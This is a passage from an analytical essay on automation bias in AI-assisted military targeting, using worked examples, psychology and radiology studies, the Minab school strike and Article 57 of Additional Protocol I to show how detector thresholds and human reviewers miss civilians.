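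*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The right threshold depends on what the software is meant to detect. A low one seems sensible for detecting civilians, since a false alarm usually means only that the crew holds fire unnecessarily. But when the software detects launchers, a false alarm can lead the crew to fire on a farm truck and kill its driver.

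### A civilian detector on 1,000 scenes

A crew needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, and how likely it is that civilians are present when there is no flag. Both answers depend on three numbers:

- p, the share of scenes that contain civilians
- h, the hit rate, which is the share of those scenes that the software flags
- f, the false alarm rate, which is the share of scenes without civilians that the software flags anyway

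The chance that a flag is right is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

and the chance that civilians are present when there is no flag is

p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

A hypothetical detector examines 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain civilians. At a strict setting, its hit rate is 70% and its false alarm rate is 5%. At a loose setting, the rates are 90% and 30%.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
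|---|---|---|
| Scenes with civilians that get a flag, of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Scenes without civilians that get a flag, of 900 | 45 | 270 |
| Flags that are right | 70 of 115 (61%) | 90 of 360 (25%) |
| Unflagged scenes that contain civilians | 30 of 885 (3.4%) | 10 of 640 (1.6%) |

If crews heeded every flag, the loose setting would protect civilians in 90 scenes and the strict setting in 70. But crews who find that three in four of the loose setting's flags are wrong may begin to disregard them. If crews heed 95% of flags at the strict setting and 70% at the loose one, the strict setting protects civilians in 66.5 scenes and the loose one in 63. The loose setting protects civilians in more scenes only if crews heed more than about 74% of its flags. Even at 70%, they would hold fire needlessly in about 189 scenes, compared with 43 at the strict setting.

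This leaves out any civilians the crew finds unaided, and it assumes that crews disregard true and false flags equally often. A crew that can check each flag would disregard false ones more often than true ones.

The percentages also change from place to place. In a town where half the scenes contain civilians, 93% of the strict setting's flags would be right, but 24% of the unflagged scenes would contain civilians. A crew that had learned in open country to trust unflagged scenes would often be wrong in the town, even with the same software.

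A single accuracy figure hides all this. The strict setting is correct in about 925 of 1,000 scenes and the loose setting in about 720. Software that never flagged anything would be correct in about 900, so it would score higher than the loose setting while protecting nobody.

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) cites a more useful pair of figures from 2018 research on airport security: scanners for cabin baggage caught 75% to 90% of explosives and raised false alarms on 6% to 20% of harmless bags. To judge how far to trust a screen that shows no detections, a drone crew would need the same two rates for people and vehicles, measured on similar footage and at the threshold in use.

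### How people respond to each kind of mistake

Psychological work on the trade-off starts from Joachim Meyer's distinction, drawn in 2001 and 2004, between compliance with flags and reliance on their absence. Compliance should depend on how often flags are right, so false alarms should erode it (the "cry wolf" effect). Reliance should depend on how often something is present without a flag, so misses should erode it.

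Losing some trust in either the machine's flags or its empty screen can be useful. People who doubt flags should make fewer commission errors per false flag, though they will also reject some true flags. People who doubt an empty screen should keep looking, and so make fewer omission errors per target the machine misses.

Lowering a threshold tends to reduce compliance and increase reliance, because flags become less trustworthy and an empty screen becomes more so. Crews who respond sensibly to the lower threshold will search unflagged scenes less. The software will miss fewer families, but crews will be less likely to notice those it does miss.

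Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory for the US Army with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left the safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced every failure correctly. A third group's aid also announced every failure but added 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which way their aid tended to err.

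The misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge themselves and overlooked 5% of the failures the aid missed. When the aid alerted them, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

The false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, longer than students with no aid took to notice a failure (0.91 seconds). They also steered poorly even before any alert, with an average error of 243, compared with 131 or less for students who had a perfect aid or none. They seem to have been checking the gauge while the aid was silent, although they didn't need to, because the aid never missed a failure.

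Distrust did not protect them from commission errors either. They still went along with 35% of the false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole aid as faulty, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. A miss may go unnoticed. In this experiment the screen flashed red or green after every trial to show whether the student had been right, so students learned of the misses too. Targeting crews rarely get such feedback, so misses may do even less to make them vigilant.

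### Drone operators under load

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues studied people who had less time to check. They tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures. One aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while another missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

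| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges, light workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before first looking at the gauges, heavy workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures caught, heavy workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay starts at the alert, or at the failure itself for pilots with no aid. Pilots whose aid raised false alarms were in the middle of inspecting a target when the alert sounded, and they took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots with no aid. Pilots whose aid missed failures looked immediately when it sounded, and they watched the gauges more closely between alerts. So far, these results fit the theory well.

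The pattern is less clear in the last row. Busy pilots did worse with either faulty aid than with no aid, and the extra glances by the group with the miss-prone aid did not make up for its misses. With a light workload, every group caught all the failures. The percentages are rough because each pilot faced only ten failures.

These two experiments lead to very different estimates of how many flags crews would heed at the loose setting in the invented example. Dixon's students responded to 93% of true alerts even when nearly half of all alerts were false. At that rate, the loose setting would protect civilians in about 84 scenes, well above the number under the strict setting. The busy drone pilots caught only 42% of failures, which would lower the loose setting's total to about 38. Neither figure transfers directly to targeting, but the gap suggests that the best threshold depends heavily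 on whether people have time to check what the software flags.

Some airports send every bag that triggers an explosives alarm straight to a second inspection, so the first screener cannot disregard the alarm. Huegli and colleagues note that other countries leave the decision to the screener because frequent false alarms slow the checkpoint down. Requiring a second look at every civilian flag would likewise prevent operators from disregarding flags, but it would add 270 unnecessary looks per 1,000 scenes at the loose setting.

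### When false alarms cause misses

False alarms may also make people worse at finding things, according to an Army-funded experiment reported in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes. One group saw tank symbols over all the tanks but also over some houses, while the other saw symbols over some of the tanks and nothing else.

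People never did worse with missing symbols than with no symbols at all, because they searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks. Even a few false symbols made people more than four times as likely to miss a tank, although every tank had a symbol above it, and twice as likely to click on something else. As false symbols became more common, people became more willing to accept them, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Monfort and colleagues think the clutter made people give up.

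Some of the harm that Monfort and colleagues attribute to false alarms may instead come from the scarcity of tanks. In each block, tanks and wrongly marked houses added up to 36. For the group with false symbols, more marked houses meant fewer tanks, down to nine in the worst block, while the other group always had 36 tanks to find. People tend to search less thoroughly for rarer things, and a scene with fewer tanks takes less time to finish.

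Huegli and colleagues found a similar effect among professionals, in a study without that problem. They tested 99 airport screeners with software that marked possible explosives but not guns or knives. Screeners missed more knives when the software had put a red frame around a harmless part of the same bag. If this carries over to targeting, lowering a launcher detector's threshold would add false launchers, and the extra boxes might also lead reviewers to overlook more civilians, whom the detector does not mark.

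Some evidence favors low thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe compared two settings of a cockpit alert that warned of approaching aircraft, with 12 student pilots using each. One setting produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and the other produced four false alarms for every miss. Pilots with the lower threshold responded about a second later in some conditions, but they were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic and steered better.

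Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. The delay may have helped, because the aircraft's paths became clearer as they approached. The two groups were also made up of different people. About 70% of the alerts at the looser setting were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against expecting the same benefit where most alerts are false. Only 25% of alerts are true at the loose setting of the invented civilian detector.

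### Gunners differ from one another

The US Army Research Laboratory studied tank gunners in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*. In one simulation, 24 students searched for enemy soldiers around their tank while operating a robot and answering questions. A belt of vibrating motors and a display showed the direction of each detected enemy. For half the students, the aid detected all ten enemies on a route but raised eight false alarms. For the others, it raised no false alarms but missed eight of the ten enemies.

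The effect depended on how well the students said they could focus and switch their attention. Those who rated themselves highly performed about equally with either aid. They ignored some of the alerts from the aid that raised false alarms and found enemies that the other aid had missed, much as Meyer's theory predicts. Those who gave themselves low ratings followed the alerts, which worked well when the aid missed nothing. They did very badly with the miss-prone aid and did not learn to search for themselves, even though it missed eight enemies in ten. They also overlooked more enemies with this aid as their other tasks became harder.

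Each of these subgroups had only about six students, so the pattern needs repeating. The study also reports that students with good attentional control noticed more civilians with the miss-prone aid, but the F statistic it gives is 3.6, below the 4.5 usually required for significance. Still, such differences could explain why experiments have had conflicting results on the effects of false alarms and misses, and they mean that a threshold that suits one reviewer may suit another badly.

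### Why a very accurate machine leaves people worse at catching its failures

A better detector can reduce false alarms and misses together, but it also changes how people behave. If only one unflagged scene in 1,000 contains civilians, a reviewer who searches every unflagged scene will find nothing 999 times for every success. The reviewer can reasonably spend that time on something else, but then loses the habit of looking and the experience of seeing the software fail.

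The drone pilots showed the start of this process. With a perfect aid, they spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges, less than half as much as pilots with no aid. If the aid had then missed a failure, they would have been less likely to be looking. Monfort and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", a term from work by Onnasch and others. It means that the more automation helps, the greater the risk when it fails.

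Comparing experiments gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Skitka's students had an aid that announced 94% of events, and they overlooked 41% of the ones it missed. Dixon's students had an aid that missed 80% of failures, and they overlooked 5% of those. The tasks were different and Dixon's students had a more explicit warning, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the aid's accuracy.

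Omission errors can fall even when crews become less vigilant. Suppose an old detector misses civilians in 30 scenes, and wary crews find them in 15 of those. A new detector misses them in only five scenes, but crews have stopped looking and catch none of these misses. The number of scenes where civilians go unseen has still fallen from 15 to five. Keeping the worse detector so that people stay alert would be a mistake.

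That reasoning fails for anything the detector isn't designed to find. In another of the Army laboratory's simulations, 20 students used an aid that pointed to every enemy soldier but never to civilians, whom the students were supposed to report themselves. They noticed 45% of the civilians without the aid and 28% with it. With the aid, they also found more enemies and did better at their other tasks, so they apparently spent the time they saved on that work.

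This is stronger evidence about unmarked civilians than the experiment with the nuclear device, because the same people worked with and without the aid, and a scene did not end when they reported an enemy. However, the participants were students, not soldiers, and they were also operating a robot. In this task, a more accurate enemy detector brings no compensating fall in the number of civilians missed, because it does not mark civilians.

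### When no reply looks like an enemy

Friend-identification systems look for the people a soldier must not shoot, rather than for enemies. FAS, an American research organisation, describes one that the US Army developed for tanks. When the gunner measures the distance to a vehicle with a laser, the system sends the vehicle an encrypted query. A friendly vehicle's transponder sends back an encrypted answer, and the gunner gets the response "friend". If the answer is invalid or never comes, the gunner gets "unknown" and has to identify the vehicle by other means.

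When a friendly vehicle's transponder is broken, the system fails to identify the vehicle as friendly, which is a miss. A gunner who takes the missing reply to mean "enemy" and fires without checking the vehicle's shape or markings makes an omission error. The label "unknown" is accurate, but a frightened gunner may still read it as "enemy".

The danger of treating a silent vehicle as an enemy depends on what share of the vehicles nearby are friendly. Suppose 95% of friendly vehicles reply and no enemy vehicle can. Among 100 friendly and 100 enemy vehicles, five friendly vehicles stay silent, so 5 of the 105 silent vehicles (about 5%) are friendly. Among 180 friendly and 20 enemy vehicles, nine friendly vehicles stay silent, so 9 of the 29 silent vehicles (31%) are friendly. A silent vehicle is more than six times as likely to be friendly in the second case, even though the equipment works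 equally well in both.

Here too, the threshold determines whether a garbled answer counts as friendly. Accepting garbled answers would spare more friends with damaged equipment, but it could also let through an enemy who had learned to imitate the signal.

Soldiers seem to depend on such aids when deciding whether to shoot. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech thesis, 12 military police fired live rounds at friendly and enemy targets. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, and goggles dimmed their view to varying degrees. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, and the size of that effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability did not significantly affect how many enemy targets they missed, although with 12 soldiers a modest effect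 could have gone undetected.

Civilians carry no military transponder, so a system of this kind returns "unknown" for them all. If 60 civilian cars are added to the 180 friendly and 20 enemy vehicles, only 20 of the 89 silent vehicles are hostile. Perfect transponders would identify the nine silent friendly vehicles but none of the 60 civilian cars.

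## Which errors can a human reviewer catch?

A gunner who gets the response "unknown" can still look at the vehicle before firing. Human-in-the-loop review similarly lets targeting staff recheck a nomination, but it can correct only some mistakes.

Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is likely, since US targeting doctrine leaves the decision to strike to military commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. But a person can make the final decision without being able to notice that it is wrong.

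### What a catch requires

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if four conditions hold:

1. The item reaches the reviewer, at least as part of an image.
2. The reviewer has evidence about it that does not come from the same machine output.
3. The reviewer looks for that kind of fault.
4. The reviewer can stop the strike.

Former military leaders told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the Minab compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

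Repeated reviews help only if the reviewers draw on different evidence. If three reviewers each catch 60% of false labels independently, only about 6% get past all three. But the second and third reviewers add almost nothing if all three compare the label with the same outdated record. Target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine, checks the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it before the strike.

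The planners may have had better evidence than an outdated label. The Decoder also says that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the school already had painted walls and a football pitch. If the image was sharp enough to show them, the reviewers failed to look for signs of a school.

A reviewer's power to stop a strike depends on time as well as authority. When a Patriot system is in automatic mode, its crew has to step in before it fires. An analyst whose orders allow 20 seconds per name may have the authority to reject a name but too little time to find a reason to.

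### Four failures

These conditions give different answers for different failures.

| Failure | Does it reach the reviewer? | Is there separate evidence? | Can reviewing nominations catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misclassified target | Yes | Often | Yes |
| An unmarked civilian visible in the imagery | Only as part of the picture | Yes, the picture itself | Only if someone searches the picture |
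| A civilian visible in no available data | No | No | No |
| An object never nominated | No | Perhaps, but not in the nomination | No |

A misclassified target is the easiest error to catch because the reviewer knows which object to check. In the farm truck case, the officer could check the label against earlier footage.

The officer had evidence of the people by the wall but no prompt to use it. The raw video counts as separate evidence, even though it was on the same screen as the software's boxes, because the camera recorded the people whether or not the software detected them. Whether a reviewer has this evidence depends on how the system presents a nomination. If it sends only a close-up of the launcher, even a careful reviewer cannot see the people by the wall.

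A reviewer cannot notice a family inside a house that no sensor or record covers. The reviewer can still say that nobody knows who is inside and ask for more surveillance before approving the strike. That may well save the family, but it depends on getting new data and on a rule or habit of treating ignorance as a reason to wait.

Objects that are never nominated are even harder to catch, because reviewers have nothing to approve or reject. The system might miss a launcher that later fires on friendly troops. It might also miss a better opportunity to attack a launcher, such as an hour when it will be alone on an empty road. An officer who approves a strike on that launcher beside a village may have examined the nomination perfectly without learning of the alternative. Reviewers also cannot treat every missing nomination as suspicious, since nearly everything a drone films should never become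 a target.

### A thousand nominations

Suppose a unit receives 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are misclassified. Civilians are present at 180 of the 900 genuine targets. The software flags the civilians at 144 of these, and the unit stops all 144 strikes. That leaves 36 genuine targets where civilians are present but the software has not flagged them.

The reviewer checks only whether each target is what the label says, and notices no unmarked civilians even by chance.

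| | Catches 60% of misclassifications | Catches 90% of misclassifications |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on wrong targets | 40 | 10 |
| Strikes on unmarked civilians | 36 | 36 |
| All failures | 76 | 46 |
| Share of failures involving unmarked civilians | 47% | 78% |

The more careful reviewer prevents 30 more wrongful strikes, which is a large improvement. Omissions make up 78% of the remaining failures, up from 47%, only because the other failures have become rarer, so the increase doesn't mean that review has got worse.

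The share of misclassifications a reviewer already catches affects where more effort would help. If a reviewer catches 60%, raising that to 90% would prevent 30 more wrongful strikes, while finding half of the unmarked civilians would prevent 18. At 90%, even perfect identity checks would prevent only 10 more, so searching for civilians becomes the better use of time.

If the civilians at 16 of the 36 strike sites are indoors and unobserved, a reviewer who searches for civilians could prevent at most the other 20 strikes. Only those 20 can involve a human omission error, because the reviewer has no evidence to overlook at the other 16 sites.

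The example counts strikes, not deaths. Unmarked civilians could account for most of the deaths even when wrong targets account for most of the failures, because a misclassified truck may have one driver while a house may hold a family of seven.

### What approval records leave out

Suppose a commander reads the log of the reviewer who caught 60% of misclassifications. It lists 144 strikes stopped because of civilian flags, 60 nominations rejected because the target was wrong, and 796 approvals. An inspector examines all 60 rejections and finds that they were correct. The log therefore appears to show that review stopped 204 bad strikes and made no mistakes.

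The 796 approvals include 76 failures, which look the same as the 720 sound strikes. An inspector who repeats the reviewer's identity check on the approvals may find some of the 40 wrong targets, but will find none of the 36 strikes on unmarked civilians, because the check only covers the target's identity. The log has no entries for objects that were never nominated.

A letter to the US defense secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) says the Minab school was on lists of "verified targets", although an analyst had raised concerns about the site by 2019. An investigator can learn from an entry like this that somebody approved a record, but also needs to know what that person compared the record with to judge the review.

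Later investigation can correct the log, but only if someone collects new evidence and the military accepts it. The US military rejected a claim from the man who survived the Barisha strike. If that decision was wrong, a tally that counts only accepted claims omits two deaths.

Doctors face the same problem when they perform a definitive test only on people who screened positive. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have cancer, and a scan flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. If the hospital biopsies only the 170 flagged people, it finds 80 cancers and misses the other 20. The scan then appears to have caught all 80 cancers in the group, when it caught 80 out of 100.

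Checking a sample of the negative results helps, but the hospital has to scale up what it finds. If it also takes biopsies from a random tenth of the 830 people without flags, it should find about two of the 20 missed cancers. Adding only those two to the total number of cancers would make the scan's detection rate look like 98%. Because the hospital checked only a tenth of the group, it has to multiply the two by ten, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

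Missed cancers are often discovered because the patient becomes ill. After a strike, discovering a miss may require someone to visit the site and ask who was there. Until that happens, a unit can go months without learning of a miss and conclude that its software misses nothing.

That belief can then affect the next review. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical software, calls this unexamined reliance "AI omission trust". The idea is theoretical, but experiments with medical images show that a machine's misses can affect even experienced readers.

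### When experts see wrong results

A radiologist's work is much like a target reviewer's. Both search images that a machine may have marked, and both can disagree with the machine. Researchers can also find out which patients had the disease, so they can count the radiologists' missed cases and false alarms.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) made up the AI results they showed to radiologists. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then with what they believed were several AI programs. In the later sessions, the made-up results labeled four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. The analysis covers five radiologists because a sixth doubted the cover story.

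Two newer studies used mistakes that real software had made. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British mammogram readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong in 28 of them, far more often than in practice.

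In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe and asked them to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. A miss here is a condition left untreated, and a false alarm is a treatment the patient did not need.

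| | Misses without AI | Misses when the AI was wrong | False alarms without AI | False alarms when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |
| Taib and colleagues | 29% | 61% | 79% | 61% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 31% | 41% | 40% | 55% |

In all three studies, people missed more when the software missed something too, even though they had the evidence in front of them and were looking for disease. These conditions make it possible for a reviewer to catch what the software missed, but they don't make it likely.

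The sizes of these effects are uncertain, especially in the X-ray study, where the figures for misses are based on four cancers and five readers. But Bernstein and colleagues also cite earlier work on mammograms by Alberdi and others, in which 21% of readers using software recognised cancers that the software had missed, compared with 46% of readers without software.

The false alarms are more surprising, because readers in Taib and colleagues' study recalled fewer healthy women for further tests when the software had marked something. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, presents this as a sign that radiologists handle false prompts well, and an editorial published with the study draws a similar contrast between the two errors.

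That interpretation seems too generous. The readers still recalled 61% of the healthy women in these cases, and the prompts may not have been very alarming. The software marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A score of 35 could easily reassure a reader who had been worried about that region, and that reader would be following the software's advice, not rejecting it.

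Both changes could also have come from readers recalling fewer women in the second round. The unaided round always came first, so the study cannot rule this out. The eye tracking gives some evidence against it, because Taib and colleagues told Hall that readers searched differently only when the software was wrong. When the software had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why misses doubled. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

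Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether record-keeping affects judgment. They told the radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists agreed with it 86.0% of the time if they expected the result to be saved and 80.5% if they did not. They may have felt safer agreeing when their disagreement would be on record. The difference is small and comes from five radiologists who faced no legal liability, but logging every override could affect targeting staff similarly.

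### Staying silent is not the same as leaving the room

If a wrong cue does so much harm, software could withhold cues that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 134 of their clinicians. The software hid all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The clinicians had first confirmed that this message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

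Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments (errors of commission) back to 41%, almost exactly the rate without AI. But clinicians still left 42% of conditions untreated (errors of omission), compared with 31% when they had no AI.

The clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed otherwise. Or the predictions still visible may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses, much as a box around a launcher draws attention away from a wall. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession, so it is weak evidence that familiarity with the software solves the problem.

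Targeting software would raise fewer false alarms if it hid its less certain detections of civilians, but the result suggests that reviewers might then search the scene less carefully than they would have without the software.

### Reviewers do reject machine advice

Review is still useful. The hypothetical reviewer who catches 60% of misclassifications prevents 60 attacks on wrong targets, and real reviewers often overrule machines.

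AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study in which six breast radiologists examined 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion. The radiologists resisted the altered advice about two thirds of the time. They followed it in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and in 34% when they made their own reading first. The published figures do not separate false alarms from misses.

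When the radiologists also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced the AI, they followed only about 17% to 18% of the altered advice. This result may overstate how much heat maps help, because the radiologists always saw them in the last session, after reading the same images twice. The researchers had also altered the recommendations but apparently kept the real model's heat maps, so the two may sometimes not have matched. When a model makes its own mistake, its heat map is more likely to fit the mistake.

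People may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. Breast screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% for two humans, because the AI raised more false alarms. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found.

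Expertise helps reviewers reject false cues. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had harmless vessels marked as aneurysms by an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, this result is only suggestive, and the experiment did not test what happened when the AI missed an aneurysm.

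Reviewers also need their own information and permission to use it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research on staff who use a risk score to screen reports for child welfare services. Staff made better decisions when they could consider other information and override the score, and this was more feasible where they had experience of deciding without the score. A targeting cell that has always worked with software may lack people with that experience.

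AI can improve accuracy on average even if it sometimes misleads people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points. If those effects stayed the same at every error rate, the feedback would help on average until it was wrong about three-quarters of the time. But this average counts every mistake equally, and incorrect feedback lowered students' accuracy twice as much, by 9.6 points.

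*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found a similar mixture. AI raised readers' overall score from 68.9% to 90.0% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When the AI was wrong, readers accepted 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. The study also says they rejected 30% of the false alarms, which is inconsistent with the 76% figure because the two add up to more than 100%. Some readers would presumably have made the same mistakes without AI, but the study does not give their unaided error rates for these images.

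Most of the evidence that people resist machine advice concerns advice they can see, including the evidence that Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes when the information came from software. But reviewers can also catch some of what the machine misses. Taib's readers still found 39% of the cancers that the software had not marked. If reviewers in the invented unit searched for civilians and found them at the same rate, they would stop about 14 of the 36 strikes. Taib's readers were experts whose whole job is to find cancers, so reviewers whose main task is to confirm launchers would probably find fewer of the civilians.

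### Is the triage trap automation bias?

Some writers, including Talbert in *The Triage Trap* (January 2026), argue that the most dangerous failures involve things a commander never sees, and that automation bias is the wrong name for them. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports American special operations forces.

In Talbert's account, a commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because he gives the machine's recommendation too much weight. In a triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander can only approve or reject the one target on the screen. Talbert calls this "decision space construction, in which options never appear at all". The Patriot shootdowns were not triage traps because the crews could see evidence against the system's classification.

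If Talbert is right, the usual advice to be sceptical of machines will not solve the problem of omissions, because a commander can doubt the building a system highlights without knowing that there was another possible target. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display alternative targets, competing explanations or uncertainty.

The argument depends on a definition of automation bias that covers only commission errors. The psychologists' definition and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also include omission errors. Under that broader definition, a person can show automation bias by overlooking an option that is missing from the screen, if they had other evidence of it and would probably have found it without the machine.

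Suppose the software highlights one building and leaves out a second, more likely site. If the commander could have opened a full list with one click, and would have checked such a list before the software was introduced, failing to open it is an omission error. If an analyst had footage of the second site but ignored it because the software ranked it low, the analyst made the omission error and the commander may have made none. If nobody had data on the second site, nobody showed automation bias, and Talbert's distinction holds.

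Talbert's own example falls in the middle. In a training exercise, software watching a hotel's cameras gave low priority to footage of a person in a simple disguise leaving by a side exit. After another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's uneven walk. The footage was still available, so an analyst who never went back to it could have made an omission error. The second sensor prompted the analyst to go back, which suggests that separate evidence mattered more than general vigilance. Talbert offers the case only as an illustration.

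The definition matters because it affects who is responsible. Counting every filtered option as a triage trap would excuse a commander who could easily have looked further, while counting every one as automation bias would blame a commander who had no way to know. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that as systems become more autonomous, human authority has more influence over design, programming and authorisation than over the final action. Responsibility for missing options that nobody at the screen could have found should likewise shift towards those earlier stages.

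Human staffs also filter options, so a commander who receives three plans does not see the ones the planners discarded. Talbert acknowledges that the problem is older than AI but argues that software filters faster and makes omissions harder to notice. This is plausible, especially if the software's display gives no sign that it left anything out. Talbert's article does not compare the options that planners and software discard when given the same intelligence, which would be necessary to show that the claim is true.

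Requiring software to display alternatives would let the reviewer see some of the options it had discarded, such as a site it had detected but ranked low. The reviewer would still not see a site that the software had never detected.

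## How could review find what the machine missed?

The law of war requires attackers to look for some of what a machine can miss. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting victims of armed conflict. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, notes that American forces must also take precautions to protect civilians.

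Article 57 contains several duties, which bear on different failures.

| Duty | Failure it bears on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | A misclassified target | The farm truck |
| Take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise civilian harm | Civilians nobody noticed | The people by the wall |
| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | A false estimate of who is present | "No civilians expected" |
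| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | Either error, once somebody notices it | A child appears on live video |
| Choose the target that endangers civilians least, where several offer a similar military advantage | An alternative the software never nominated | The same launcher, later, on an empty road |

The duty to cancel does little about omission errors, because it applies only once something "becomes apparent", and nothing became apparent to the officer who overlooked the people by the wall. The duties to verify and to take precautions apply earlier and require people to go looking. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, argues that discussions of military AI have concentrated on the duty not to attack civilians and neglected these affirmative duties.

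How much checking the law requires depends on the meaning of "feasible". A declaration by one member state, reproduced by the UN agency WIPO, ties the word to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. On that reading, what the planners of the Minab strike had to check depends on which records they could open and how much time they had. It is less clear whether a military can plead ignorance if it chose not to connect its own databases.

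The last duty in the table is hard to fulfil if software has already narrowed the choice. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of such software since October 2023. They argue that systems presented as mere aids now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

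Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that a person carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the cycle. That would involve people earlier, but they would still review only targets the machine had generated.

### When is failing to notice a crime?

A military can breach Article 57 without any individual committing a crime. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks when a person who failed to correct a machine could be guilty of a war crime. Coco writes about autonomous weapons but includes systems where a human must approve each target, and much of the analysis therefore applies to decision support. In one scenario, which closely resembles the launcher case, the target is lawful, but the machine has not detected the civilians nearby and nobody weighs the harm to them.

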